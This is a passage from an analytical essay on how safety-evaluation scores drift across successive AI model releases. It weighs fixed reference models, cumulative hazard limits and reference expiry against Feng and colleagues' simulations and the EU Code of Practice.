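OpenAI wrote that GPT-5.3 Instant was better than GPT-5.1 Instant on average. But in an unweighted mean of the eight published categories, GPT-5.3 Instant scores lower, at 90.5% against 90.9%. OpenAI may have weighted the categories by their number of conversations, so whether a model looks better or worse than the one two releases earlier can depend on weights that readers cannot see.

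The same model's score also differs between cards. GPT-5.1 Instant scored 89.7%, 95.9% and 92.3% on hate, a spread nearly as large as some of the changes between models. This may be partly because OpenAI updated the model between cards. OpenAI also keeps revising the tests and categories. GPT-5.2 Instant scored slightly better than GPT-5.1 Instant on violence in the GPT-5.2 card, but worse on graphic violence or physical injury in the next card. Before releasing GPT-5.3 Instant, OpenAI also introduced simulated conversations to test mental health, emotional reliance and self-harm.

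These results do not show that OpenAI's models decline in general, and a developer can reverse a regression if it keeps measuring it. The Thinking models got worse on hate with GPT-5.1, but the share of safe replies then rose from 82.4% to 92.3% with GPT-5.2 Thinking.

### Ways to limit the drift

The developer can compare each new model with a fixed reference, meaning one chosen earlier version, as well as with its predecessor. If the reference has a failure rate of 2% and the margin is one point, no later release could exceed 3%. *A victim of its own progress*, an article on migraine drugs, recommends a similar remedy, basing margins partly on the older drug's trials against a placebo. Under global equivalence, a fixed reference catches the harm from changing weights, but it would not stop the rise in weapons help in the example, because version 5 still has a much lower total than version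 1.

The cost is that an old reference becomes too lenient once models improve. Feng and colleagues compared three choices of reference in several simulations, including these:

| Each update must pass against | Sensitivity after steady decline | Sensitivity after gains, then ups and downs | Average sensitivity during rapid improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| The latest approved version | 71.5% | 80.1% | 77.1% |
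| The first version | 77.9% | 74.9% | 77.9% |
| All approved versions | 77.8% | 79.9% | 75.3% |

The first version was a good reference when the proposed updates were getting worse. In the second simulation, however, the software lost much of what it had gained with that same reference. An old AI model may also be useless as a reference for new abilities. For example, a model that could not operate a computer has no failures to compare against on tasks that require one.

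The developer can set a cumulative limit for each hazard category, capping its total rise since the reference version. If help with weapons may rise by at most 5 per 1,000 over all releases, version 2 of the example passes and version 3 fails, regardless of improvements in other categories. But one early release can use up most of the allowance and leave almost none for later releases, even if they offer larger benefits.

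Dividing the allowance equally between releases would be fairer but would take far more testing. Splitting one percentage point over ten releases gives each a margin of 0.1 points. At a failure rate of 2%, testing to that margin takes about 240,000 prompts per version, instead of 2,400 for the full point. Comparing every release directly with the reference takes fewer prompts because the whole limit applies each time.

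**Comparison with the best earlier version.** This rule protects improvements as well as the starting level. In the table above, requiring each update to pass a comparison with every approved version prevented most of the decline in the first two simulations. In the third, the requirement slowed the approval of good updates, partly because Feng and colleagues also used stricter statistical tests with it.

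A developer that takes the best earlier result in each category holds new models to a combination of scores that no single model has achieved. In the GPT-5.5 Instant card, for example, GPT-5.1 had the best earlier score on hate, while GPT-5.2 had the best on both violent and non-violent illicit behaviour. Comparing with one complete earlier version avoids this, but someone then has to weight the categories to decide which version was best overall.

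**Expiry of the reference.** The developer can retire a reference after a fixed period and assess the next model in full. Feng and colleagues suggest something similar, in which experts carry out a comprehensive review every couple of years and automatic rules approve updates in between. This removes lucky scores and outdated tests, but it requires a full assessment each time. If that assessment only compares the current model with its recent predecessors, it will accept all the drift so far, so the new reference has to meet an absolute standard.

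The EU Code of Practice sets no fixed expiry date for a reference model, but a model can lose that status, for instance if new evidence gives reasonable grounds to think its risks are unacceptable. The developer then has six months to deal with any later model it had treated as "similarly safe or safer". According to Samwald and colleagues, it must either find another safe reference model that the later model matches, or complete every part of the assessment it had skipped or reduced.

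The code also appears to prevent long chains of comparisons. A reference model released under the code must have completed the full risk assessment, so a model that skipped parts of it probably cannot serve as a reference. If so, each small permitted difference is measured from a fully assessed model, and the differences cannot accumulate from one release to the next.

The drawbacks are more full assessments and a risk during the six-month period. Appendix 2 does not require the developer to withdraw the later model in that period, so people could keep using it for months after the main evidence for its safety had failed, although the developer must continue to assess its risks. Six months seems reasonable if the reference model lost its status because information was missing, but much too long if somebody has found a reliable way to get weapons instructions from the reference model.
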